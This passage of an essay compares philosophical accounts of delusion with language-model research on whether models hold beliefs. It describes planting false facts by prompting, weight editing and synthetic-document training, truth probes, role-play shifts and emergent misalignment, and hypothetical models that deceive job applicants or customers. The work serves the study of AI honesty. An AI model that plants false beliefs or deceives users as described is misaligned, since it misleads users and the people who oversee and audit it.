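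Patients who ignore a contradiction, as most did in the study Tumulty discussed, are harder to classify. If they didn't care about the contradiction, their delusions fail Ganapini's test. But people also ignore things they find threatening, and Ganapini counts avoiding evidence as a sign of belief. An interviewer would have to find out whether these patients felt uncomfortable, for instance by seeing whether they later avoided the subject.

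Her approach could make the choice between belief and bimagination less arbitrary, because it directs attention to something observable that nobody chose to fit Capgras delusion. It draws on extensive research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes conflict. She also recommends looking at delusions case by case, and allows that one that never affects inference or action may not be a belief, especially if contradictions don't trouble the patient. But her test concerns only one part of belief's role. Although JK passes it, someone who thinks action matters most would still want to know what JK did during the rest of the day.

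### Describing processes instead

Porcher would rather give up the question of which attitude a delusion is. He thinks the dispute is largely about words, and supports this with a test from Dub's dissertation, which is to ban the disputed word and see whether people can still have the argument. If two people disagree about whether a cucumber is a fruit, but agree that it contains seeds and that nobody puts it in a fruit salad, they have nothing left to argue about once they stop using the word "fruit".

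Some of the dispute about delusion disappears in this way. Bortolotti and Schwitzgebel could agree on everything a patient says, feels and does and still disagree about whether to call her a borderline believer. Egan's disagreement with a doxasticist partly survives, though. Without using the word "belief", they can still ask whether Fred would start searching for Wilma if his motivation returned and he had nothing to fear. A doxasticist who blames his inaction on low motivation or fear should say yes. Egan can say no, because on his view searching may never have been among the effects of Fred's state. This is a question about Fred's psychology, and his behaviour might answer it if he recovered his motivation before he lost his delusion.

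Porcher recommends describing the processes that produce delusions, at every level from the brain to the patient's experience. For example, the German judge Daniel Paul Schreber wrote in his memoirs that God had entered into contact with his nerves and that everything that happened referred to him. Porcher doubts that it helps to ask whether Schreber believed, imagined or bimagined this. He would instead ask what caused Schreber's experiences and why Schreber interpreted them as he did.

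This is sensible advice for research on causes, and it suits delusions like Schreber's, which changed his whole sense of the world, better than it suits a single odd claim. But researchers also need to know what to study. As López-Silva and colleagues point out, someone who thinks delusions are imaginings will study how imagination works and breaks down, while someone who thinks they are beliefs will study how people form and revise beliefs. They add that opinions differ on how much this kind of classification helps.

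A description of processes must also include how the patient responds to the delusional thought. One man with Capgras delusion attacks the supposed impostor, and another sits down to dinner with her. To explain the difference, researchers would have to find out how the thought affects each man's reasoning, feelings and decisions. They could do this without using the word "belief", but they would still be describing the delusion's functional role.

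## Experiments on how far language models use what they assert, 2021 to 2026

Researchers have also studied how far a claim affects reasoning and action in language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model predicts the next piece of text. Developers train it by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts a huge collection of writing well. They then usually train it further to answer questions.

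This training does not guarantee that a claim the model makes in one answer will shape what it writes elsewhere. A model might state that cakes bake at 450°F and then, when someone asks for a program to control an oven, set the temperature to 350°F. It might also change its answer when a question is reworded. Researchers can look for these inconsistencies without first deciding whether a model can believe anything. They also have an advantage over psychiatrists, because they can put two questions to identical copies of a model, while a patient's state of mind may change from one day to the next, as Fred's may have done.

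### Small models in 2021

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) trained models with about 100 million parameters to answer factual questions or to judge claims true or false. They first checked whether a model gave the same answer to two wordings of a question, such as which team Ali Kanaan plays for and which team he is associated with. The answers matched 69.5% of the time on one set of questions and only 25.8% on another. On the first set, they matched 91.8% of the time when the model's original answer was right and 61.4% when it was wrong. Many of the wrong answers may have been little more than guesses that changed with the wording.

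The test of inference used pairs of claims in which the first implies the second, such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and "a viper has a brain". When the models correctly accepted the first claim, they got the second right 85.6% of the time, but they could have learned the two facts separately. A more revealing test is whether a model that denies the second claim also denies the first, as it should. The models did so only 16.5% of the time.

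Hase and colleagues changed a model's answers one at a time, by adjusting its weights, and recorded which other answers changed. The connections between answers looked mostly random. In a set of 10,444 claims, the most influential 5% of changes each altered at least about 390 other answers. The researchers concluded that such models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

These tests covered assertion and inference but not action, because the models only answered questions. By 2025, researchers were working with models about 700 times as large, which could write programs and defend a position in conversation. The 2021 percentages are weak evidence about those models, although later researchers still ask whether a model that asserts a claim also stands by it in other wordings and accepts its consequences.

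### Planting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a model and measured how deeply the model adopted them. A false fact is easy to trace because the model would be unlikely to use it unless it had been planted. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and they planted 24 facts, one at a time.

Some of the facts were plausible, such as the claim that Kansas voters passed an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when in fact they rejected it. Others were "egregious", such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. If that were true, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the pull between them to an eighth, whereas it really falls to a quarter. For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then tried three ways of planting it:

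- **Prompting:** Another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for Llama to read before the conversation, and the researchers used the most effective set.
- **Editing:** A program changed selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake.
- **Synthetic documents:** The researchers generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that supported the false fact, and trained the model on them along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

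To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly. The tasks for the cake fact included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. To test robustness, they challenged the model in several ways, including a debate in which a second model pointed out contradictions. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

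| Test | Prompting | Editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and other practical tasks | Usually follows the false fact, unless it is egregious | Seldom follows it | Usually follows it, unless it is egregious |
| Indirect consequences and estimates | Often follows it | Seldom follows it | Often follows it |
| An instruction to reason from first principles | Follows it much less | Fails to keep it | Follows it only slightly less |
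| A request to find what is false in a text that states the fact | Often finds the error | Fails to keep the fact | Misses the error, except in the least plausible facts |
| A four-turn debate | Often gives it up | Fails to keep it | Keeps most facts, but not some egregious ones |

The Kansas fact shows the difference between prompting and training on documents. In one exchange, the prompted model said that the amendment had passed. The user then told the model that this answer came from another model with some false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with the answer. It replied that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. Given the same challenge, the model trained on documents quibbled about the details of an abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

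How well a fact took hold depended a good deal on how plausible it was. The probability the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

After training on the documents, the model used the false inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers prompted it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly labelled the law as false.

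This looks like circumscription, but it differs from the case of the woman who calmly eats food she says is poisoned, because she seems to assert the claim and ignore it at the same moment. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model to criticise its own answer about an egregious fact and then answer again, the second answer was much more likely to be true. So the model seems to have switched answers once the question gave it a reason to look for a mistake. Rowbottom's shifting credences would describe this quite well, since one can say in advance what makes the answer change.

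Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). It changed its position partway through in no more than about 10% of cases. In one case, it noted that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F.

### Ruling out pretence

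To test whether the model trained on documents was only pretending to believe the false fact, Slocum and colleagues told a copy without that training to pretend that the fact was true. The copy kept up the pretence on direct questions, but often dropped it when told to examine its own reasoning or when a false answer would have caused real harm. The model trained on documents kept to its planted fact more often in those situations, at least when the fact was fairly plausible. This is some evidence that the documents did more than teach it to pretend, since people also tend to stop pretending when something important depends on it.

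In another version, the researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false fact was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model reverted to the true fact. Warnings that a document was false had much less effect. Models trained on documents with these warnings still learned the plausible falsehoods, and learned only the egregious ones less well. Training a model to pretend therefore seems to matter more than labelling its training documents as false.

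When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the model often gave up the planted false fact. The original model was about as easy to mislead with a search result that supported the falsehood. In this respect the planted facts resembled the rest of the model's knowledge, though the model didn't revise either especially well in response to evidence.

Slocum and colleagues measured assertion, inference and response to evidence. They measured action only through written output, such as code for an oven. They didn't measure emotion, and it isn't obvious what would count as a fitting emotion in a language model.

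*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined prompting with training on documents that took for granted whatever facts the prompt listed. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still backed down when someone challenged them over several turns.

### What a probe can detect

People can say things they don't think are true, so researchers want evidence about a model besides its answers. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations for statements they know to be true or false. The probe learns how much weight to give each number so that the weighted total is high for true statements and low for false ones. Researchers can then apply the probe to new statements.

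Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. For most planted facts, except the most egregious, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. It did this whether the facts were planted through prompting or synthetic documents, so the probe alone would not have shown that the prompted models gave up their facts under pressure.

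In a stricter test, researchers looked for any probe that could tell planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and included 20 topics about which they had planted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe identified most of the false facts, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

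A probe that detects a planted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained an unusually large number of words expressing surprise, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal or surprising a statement was. It also relied on a pattern that appears when the model processes "what if" questions, such as how long a snail would take to go round the moon. Planted facts may therefore have something in common with hypothetical ones, but this could also be a side effect of how the researchers wrote the documents.

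More generally, a probe may pick up something that merely goes along with truth in its training examples, such as how plausible a statement sounds or how often people make it, and so give wrong results where that link doesn't hold. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

### Playing a historical figure

Probes could be especially useful when a model plays a role, because we can then learn little about its usual answers from what it says. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the term "default belief" for what a model consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To find it, the researchers ask each question five times and keep only those the model gets right. They count any answer that contradicts the default as a lie, even if the model is only playing a character. This gives a clear standard for testing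 probes, but it makes the assistant's answers the honest ones by definition.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 figures from the past, including Darwin and Thucydides. They wrote false claims that each character would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible "aether". They compared these with other false claims, on the same topics, that the character would have rejected.

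They put the probe's scores on a common scale. If *f* is the average score of false statements and *t* the average score of true ones, a statement with score *s* gets

(*s* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

A typical false statement therefore gets 0 and a typical true one gets 1. For example, if *f* is −2 and *t* is 3, a score of −1 becomes 0.2.

They also tested the models' behaviour. They presented a false claim as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" and recorded whether the model stood by it. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 after three kinds of training. In the first, the model learned from 300 answers in the character's voice. In the second, it learned from a written description of the character's outlook and from reflections on itself in that role. The third produced "emergent misalignment",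 in which training on a narrow kind of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" on the probe | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The misaligned model faced different false claims. The shift of 0.28 is for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible, while the two percentages cover a wider range.)

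After the first kind of training, the model answered in character 98% of the time when asked about things like its name and birthplace. But it seldom defended the character's mistaken views, and it often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. Simply telling the model whom to play also changed the probe's readings very little. In these experiments, the readings mostly followed the model's usual answers.

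The role still had some effect, since the probe gave somewhat higher truth scores to falsehoods that the character would have accepted than to those the character would have rejected. Deeper character training had a stronger effect, making the model 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths that the character's contemporaries would have rejected.

The probe's scores fit the models' behaviour only loosely. The model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. Plausibility may explain some of this. After the first kind of training, the characters' false claims averaged 0.43 on the scale, but the training added only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38. That is well above typical falsehoods, perhaps because ideas that educated people once held still sound reasonable.

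Withdrawing a claim isn't clear evidence of disbelief either. The misaligned Llama model stood by ordinary truths only 35% of the time, so it must give way easily when someone mentions experts. Comparing claims is more informative. After training on answers in character, the model defended 65% of the true statements its character would have accepted, against 14% of the false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues have good evidence about assertion, inference and response to challenge. They didn't test whether a model playing Darwin would act on the character's views, for instance when designing an experiment.

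### Conversations that reverse the probe

Other experiments had nearly the opposite result. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on yes-or-no questions and tracked its scores over a conversation. They used the probe to score each question followed by the right answer, then by the wrong one, and subtracted the second score from the first. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the difference is 3. If the scores swap, the difference is −3, and the probe now classifies the wrong answer as the factual one.

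A simple prompt caused such a swap. When Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters, that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the probe's readings for basic science questions also reversed. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They then trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so that an instruction to reverse the answers would no longer reverse its readings.

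Some conversations reversed the better probe too. In one, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. Another concerned whether the model was conscious. In both, the readings reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general science. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Right answers with no earlier conversation | After the chakra conversation | After the consciousness conversation |
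|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% | Not tested |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | Not tested | 36% |

(What counts as a right answer is more open to dispute for consciousness than for chakras.)

Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed the text as though it had. A conversation in which Gemma did write its own replies had similar effects. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings went back and forth as Gemma took each side. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them. Lampinen and colleagues think the readings follow the role the model is playing, and that a model takes on a role more fully in a conversation than in an obvious story.

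The probe doesn't seem to measure a stable opinion in this setting. If a model's beliefs were whatever the probe detected, Gemma's belief about its own consciousness would have changed every time the speaker changed. The experiment covered only short answers and activations, so it didn't test whether the model would use the chakra claims in a practical task, such as giving medical advice. The researchers also couldn't establish whether the activations they measured caused the model's answers.

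The two sets of results may be compatible. In both, ordinary modern facts mostly kept their usual readings while the model played a role. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used settled historical errors and often set up the role with a short description, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used whole conversations about less settled subjects. The models also differed, and in the Gemma family the effect was weaker at 12 billion parameters and almost absent at 4 billion. Finding out which difference matters would require testing the same claims with the same probe and model, setting up the role once with a short prompt and once with a long conversation.

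## Whether language model states need an intermediate category

Slocum and colleagues planted a false law of gravity in a language model. The model used the law in calculations but called it false when they asked it to find errors in a text. Its state played at most part of the role of a belief, so one might call it an in-between state. But that makes sense only if language models can have beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether they can.

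### Theories on which models have beliefs

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that some language models can have beliefs and others generally can't, depending on how they were trained. Beliefs aim at truth, so a false belief is defective in a way that a false daydream isn't. If developers train a model only to predict text, its internal states only have to help it predict the text, whether or not the text is true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states generally aren't beliefs. But developers usually go on to train a model with people's ratings of its answers. If the raters reward truthfulness, the model's states can come to aim at truth and so become beliefs. Those beliefs should also be consistent, so a model that accepted both a claim and its negation would be irrational.

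On this view, a model has beliefs only if its developers chose its training text because the text was true. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish such developers from those whose text just happens to be true, though both could end up with the same model, giving the same answers. The distinction may be defensible as philosophy, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what the model will do.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think that a model can keep track of the truth merely as a means of predicting text. Evolution selected people for reproducing, after all, and they still keep track of the truth about many things. A state inside a model is belief-like, in their view, to the extent that it meets four requirements:

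- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about settled matters.
- **Coherence:** it stays the same when someone rewords a claim, and reverses when someone negates it.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use:** it helps to determine what the model writes.

Some probes had seemed to find such a state. But when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the accuracy of one method on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so it had apparently detected something other than truth. Their account already allows for borderline cases without a new attitude, because a state can meet each requirement to varying degrees.

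In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make the stronger claim that language agents have beliefs on almost every leading theory of belief. Language agents are programs that give a language model a written memory, goals and plans. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated village, and one whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a sentence in an agent's memory can play the role of a belief, because the program uses it to plan what the agent does. The main exception to their claim is Schwitzgebel's theory, on which an agent without conscious experience would be a borderline believer at best.

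Murray Shanahan has urged more caution. His *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) denied that a simple question-answering system intends to communicate anything, and pointed out that it doesn't inhabit the world its users share. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he said he hadn't meant to take a position on what belief is. He finds it natural to speak loosely of a chatbot's beliefs, and thinks the need for caution lessens as systems take in images, fetch web pages and run code. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats everyday talk as some reason to ascribe beliefs to models, provided "belief" doesn't imply anything as demanding as consciousness.

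### Quasi-belief is not in-between belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposes that models have "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes a claim if one can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs, so that people can discuss what a model will do without settling that question. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his warning that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

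Schwitzgebel suggests almost the same thing in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He introduces "belief*", which has the behavioural side of belief but needn't involve any experience. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so, relies on it where relevant, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions and doesn't change its answer without new evidence. He thought models in early 2025 met these conditions for very well-known facts but not in general. In March of that year, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

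A quasi-belief can have the whole behavioural role of a belief, with the question of consciousness left open. In-between believing means that part of the role is missing. The two ideas can come apart, as these invented cases show. They borrow Schwitzgebel's example of a nursing robot, and assume that the robot has no experiences:

| Who says that the pills are in the drawer | What happens at pill time | Quasi-belief | Schwitzgebel's verdict |
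|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse | She goes to the drawer and is surprised if it is empty | Yes | Believes it |
| A robot | It goes to the drawer and reports a problem if it is empty | Yes | In between, because it feels no surprise |
| A nurse | She searches the cupboard, for no apparent reason | Doubtful | In between |
| A robot | It searches the cupboard, for no apparent reason | Doubtful | In between at best |

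The word "in-between" is of little use to the robot's owner, because it applies both to the robot that fetches the pills and to the one that looks in the wrong place. If models have no experiences, every claim they make expresses at best an in-between belief, even the claim that Paris is the capital of France. Comparing claims requires leaving consciousness aside and asking how much of belief's behavioural role is present in each case. "Quasi-belief" and Schwitzgebel's "belief*" both leave consciousness aside in this way.

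Some philosophers want a category just for machines. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, an essay on his own website, argues that interpreting models as believers ascribes too much to them, and looks for a middle view. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) reads scientists differently. When they say that a model has a certain credence, they mean a credence, not some similar state that one might call a "schmedence". (Whether models really have credences is another matter, and the paper finds the evidence inconclusive.)

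Schwitzgebel has a practical argument against using separate words for belief-like states that differ only in what underlies them. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan, who acts and feels exactly as she does but has a very different brain, "schmelieves" it. People would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and would use it far more often than "believes" or "schmelieves". This argument works well against a category based only on what a model is made of, but not against one based on a difference in behaviour, which bimagination and acceptance are supposed to capture. Egan and Frankish proposed these attitudes for people, so applying them to models means reasoning from their definitions.

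### Bimagination and a chatbot that plays Darwin

Suppose a museum's chatbot plays Darwin and tells a visitor that light travels through an invisible aether. If it drops this claim as soon as the visitor asks it to stop playing Darwin, we can describe it as pretence, without a mixture of belief and imagination. We would need the mixture only if the claim kept some of a belief's effects outside the role. For example, the chatbot might rely on the aether when helping a student with an optics problem, with no mention of Darwin, but deny that the aether exists when the student asks. Egan didn't say which of a belief's effects a bimagining has, so a bimagining could produce this pattern or, equally, the reverse, in which the chatbot affirms the aether but never uses it.

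Belief and imagining are also harder to tell apart in a language model than in a person. A person can imagine something silently without changing her beliefs, and she can usually say which is which. In a model, the main sign of imagining is that its statements in a role differ from those it makes as an ordinary assistant. But the assistant may be a role too. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024), Shanahan discusses the idea that everything such agents do is "merely" role play. If so, Darwin and the assistant are both characters, and the model has no belief for the imagining to mix with. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, places the make-believe in people's dealings with chatbots. On that view, the visitor is imagining that she is talking to Darwin, and the chatbot need not be imagining anything.

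Congdon thinks that role play makes even quasi-belief unhelpful, since a prompt to act as a villain instantly inverts what the model seems to believe. This seems hasty, since an actor's lines change with her part and nobody concludes that she has no beliefs. A model that plays a poisoner and always names the wrong antidote may be using information about the right one to avoid it. Chalmers thinks that a consistent core of behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none on some subjects. The experiments with historical characters support him on ordinary facts, which mostly survived the change of role. But Gemma's answers about chakras after a long conversation are a better example for Congdon.

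### Acceptance and a premise from the prompt

Acceptance seems to fit models more naturally, because people often give them premises to work from. Suppose a user tells a model to assume that 80 guests will come to a wedding. The model plans ten tables of eight and orders 80 meals. If she asks whether 80 people will really come, it replies that the number was her assumption. This resembles Bratman's example of budgeting for building work.

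On Frankish's account, an acceptance should affect deliberate actions more than habitual ones. The nearest equivalent in a model might be the difference between writing out its reasoning and answering at once. If the model accepts the figure in Frankish's sense, it should stick to 80 more reliably when it reasons step by step. If it is equally reliable both ways, calling its state an acceptance would add nothing to the explanation. This comparison is loose, though, because the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer.

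When a conversation ends, a model without a lasting memory loses everything it learned there, including a news report that it had good reason to trust. Losing the premise at that point therefore doesn't show that it was an acceptance. A defence lawyer at home remembers that she treated her client as innocent in court, but she no longer reasons that way. A fresh copy of the model has no memory of the premise at all. Chalmers ties each quasi-believer to the thread of one conversation, so on his view the believer stops existing when the thread ends, rather than dropping the premise. A fairer test would stay within one conversation. After finishing the seating plan, the user could ask how many guests usually come when a couple invites 80, and see whether the model still answers 80.

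The bigger problem is motive, because Frankish distinguishes non-doxastic acceptance from belief by the person's reason for adopting it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes people who might have a practical reason to accept that a chatbot is conscious, namely precaution, without judging that it is. The model plans for 80 guests because its developers trained it to follow instructions, and it isn't clear that this gives it a reason of its own. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models can't plausibly have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. If they have no intentions of any kind, they can't adopt a policy either.

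Frankish might reply that his level 1 states are only dispositions to behave. A model that reliably does what users ask behaves as if it wanted to help them, and this quasi-desire might be motive enough. One could investigate the motive by giving the model evidence against the premise, such as a message that 30 guests have cancelled. A model that planned for 80 because this seemed true should revise its plan, while one that was only following an instruction might mention the cancellations and keep to 80. But a helpful assistant would probably change the plan in either case, since the user presumably wants just enough chairs. Dub's version of acceptance needs no motive, but it relies on feelings, which a model may not have.

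Computer scientists have defined "acceptance" without reference to motives or feelings. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains a definition by Ward and colleagues on which an agent accepts a claim if it acts as though it were certain that the claim is true. The agent believes the claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false. Researchers can test this by changing what the agent observes. But the definition is a substitute for belief, and doesn't pick out a policy that someone might follow while believing the opposite. The wedding planner also accepts in this sense that there will be 80 guests, but so does someone who has counted them.

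### Is one number enough?

In-between believing applies most easily to claims that a model uses only in some contexts, such as the planted law of gravity. It doesn't predict which contexts those will be, and Schwitzgebel doesn't mean it to. But one can ask how often models need such a description. A single degree of confidence was enough to describe Nora, who was unsure when the library closed, but not Vera, who said that it closed at five and behaved as if it didn't. If a model is like Nora, its degree of confidence should be enough to predict both what it says and what it decides.

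Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested almost exactly this. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities and decisions. They estimated a single degree of belief from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For instance, they estimated from a model's probability judgements how strongly it believed that a patient had kidney disease, and used this to predict whether it would recommend a test.

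For the most capable models, these predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each case with two numbers, which might have revealed a mismatch between a model's statements and the basis for its decisions, but this did not detectably improve the predictions.

A good prediction could still hide a mismatch. If a model always said 60% when it acted as though the probability were 30%, the method could learn to translate one figure into the other. So Smolin and Wilder ran a stricter test using instructions that should lead to the same decision. In one version, they told the model to act if the probability was above a third. In another, they told it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. If *z* is its degree of belief, acting is then better when

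2*z* > 1 − *z*,

which means when *z* is above 1/3. They fitted a common rule to some kinds of instruction and used it to predict responses to a kind it hadn't covered. For the most capable models this still worked well, even in a new subject area.

This is good evidence that capable models seldom resemble Vera when they judge an uncertain matter without an assigned role or a planted falsehood. It is weaker evidence about the cases that look most like delusions, where a model asserts something that conflicts with the rest of its training, because Smolin and Wilder didn't test such claims. The models also only wrote down their decisions and never had to carry them out.

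### What an honesty test needs

The argument against a new category is that it may add nothing to a list of the model's dispositions. A programmer who knows when a model uses the planted law of gravity and when it rejects the law can tell where the model is likely to go wrong. It wouldn't help her to learn that the model also bimagines the law, or is in between believing it and not believing it.

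Someone judging whether a model is honest may want more than a list, because they need to know what the model believes. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Herrmann and Levinstein give this as one reason to measure belief. They imagine a model that interviews job applicants and gives respectable reasons for its recommendations while actually basing them on race or gender.

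Asking the model isn't enough. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring its credence in a claim by how likely it is to answer "yes" when someone asks whether the claim is true, leaving out replies that neither affirm nor deny it:

credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.15 and evasive replies 0.25, its credence is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. But they point out that this measures only "revealed" belief, and fails if the model has learned to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, deals with this by first checking whether a model's answers to related questions indicate a consistent belief. Larger models passed these checks more often. If a model's answers are inconsistent, such a test has no belief to compare its statement with, so it can't show that the model lied.

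An auditor who questions a fresh copy of a model may also miss beliefs that another copy formed while reasoning. Smolin and Wilder let models reason about a case, then questioned several copies that shared the same reasoning. They found that the models' degrees of belief changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on. A copy that has reasoned its way to a false conclusion may state it sincerely, although a fresh copy would deny it.

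An intermediate category could make the auditor's job harder. Suppose that a shop's assistant program tells customers that a battery lasts ten years, when it really lasts six. The auditor finds one of these patterns:

| What the program does elsewhere | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Tells staff six years and budgets for replacements after six | It is deceiving customers |
| Tells staff ten years and budgets for replacements after ten | It is mistaken |
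| Says six or ten depending on how someone words the question | It has no settled belief |

In the top row, the program asserts something firmly to customers but doesn't use it anywhere else. From the outside, this looks like circumscription. Philosophers who discuss Capgras delusion can usually assume that the patient is sincere and ask why he doesn't act on what he says, but a model's sincerity is itself in doubt. A category for claims that a speaker asserts but doesn't use would include both deceptive and confused programs.

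The auditor can tell them apart by checking what changes the answer. She has good reason to suspect deception if it changes with who is asking, always in the shop's favour, but not if it changes with trivial rewording. She may still need a cut-off for calling something a belief. She could decide in advance to require, say, the same answer to nine out of ten rewordings and a budget that agrees with it, though another auditor might reasonably require eight. A program that falls below the cut-off isn't lying to customers, but she can still fault it for telling them "ten years" with a confidence that its other answers don't support.
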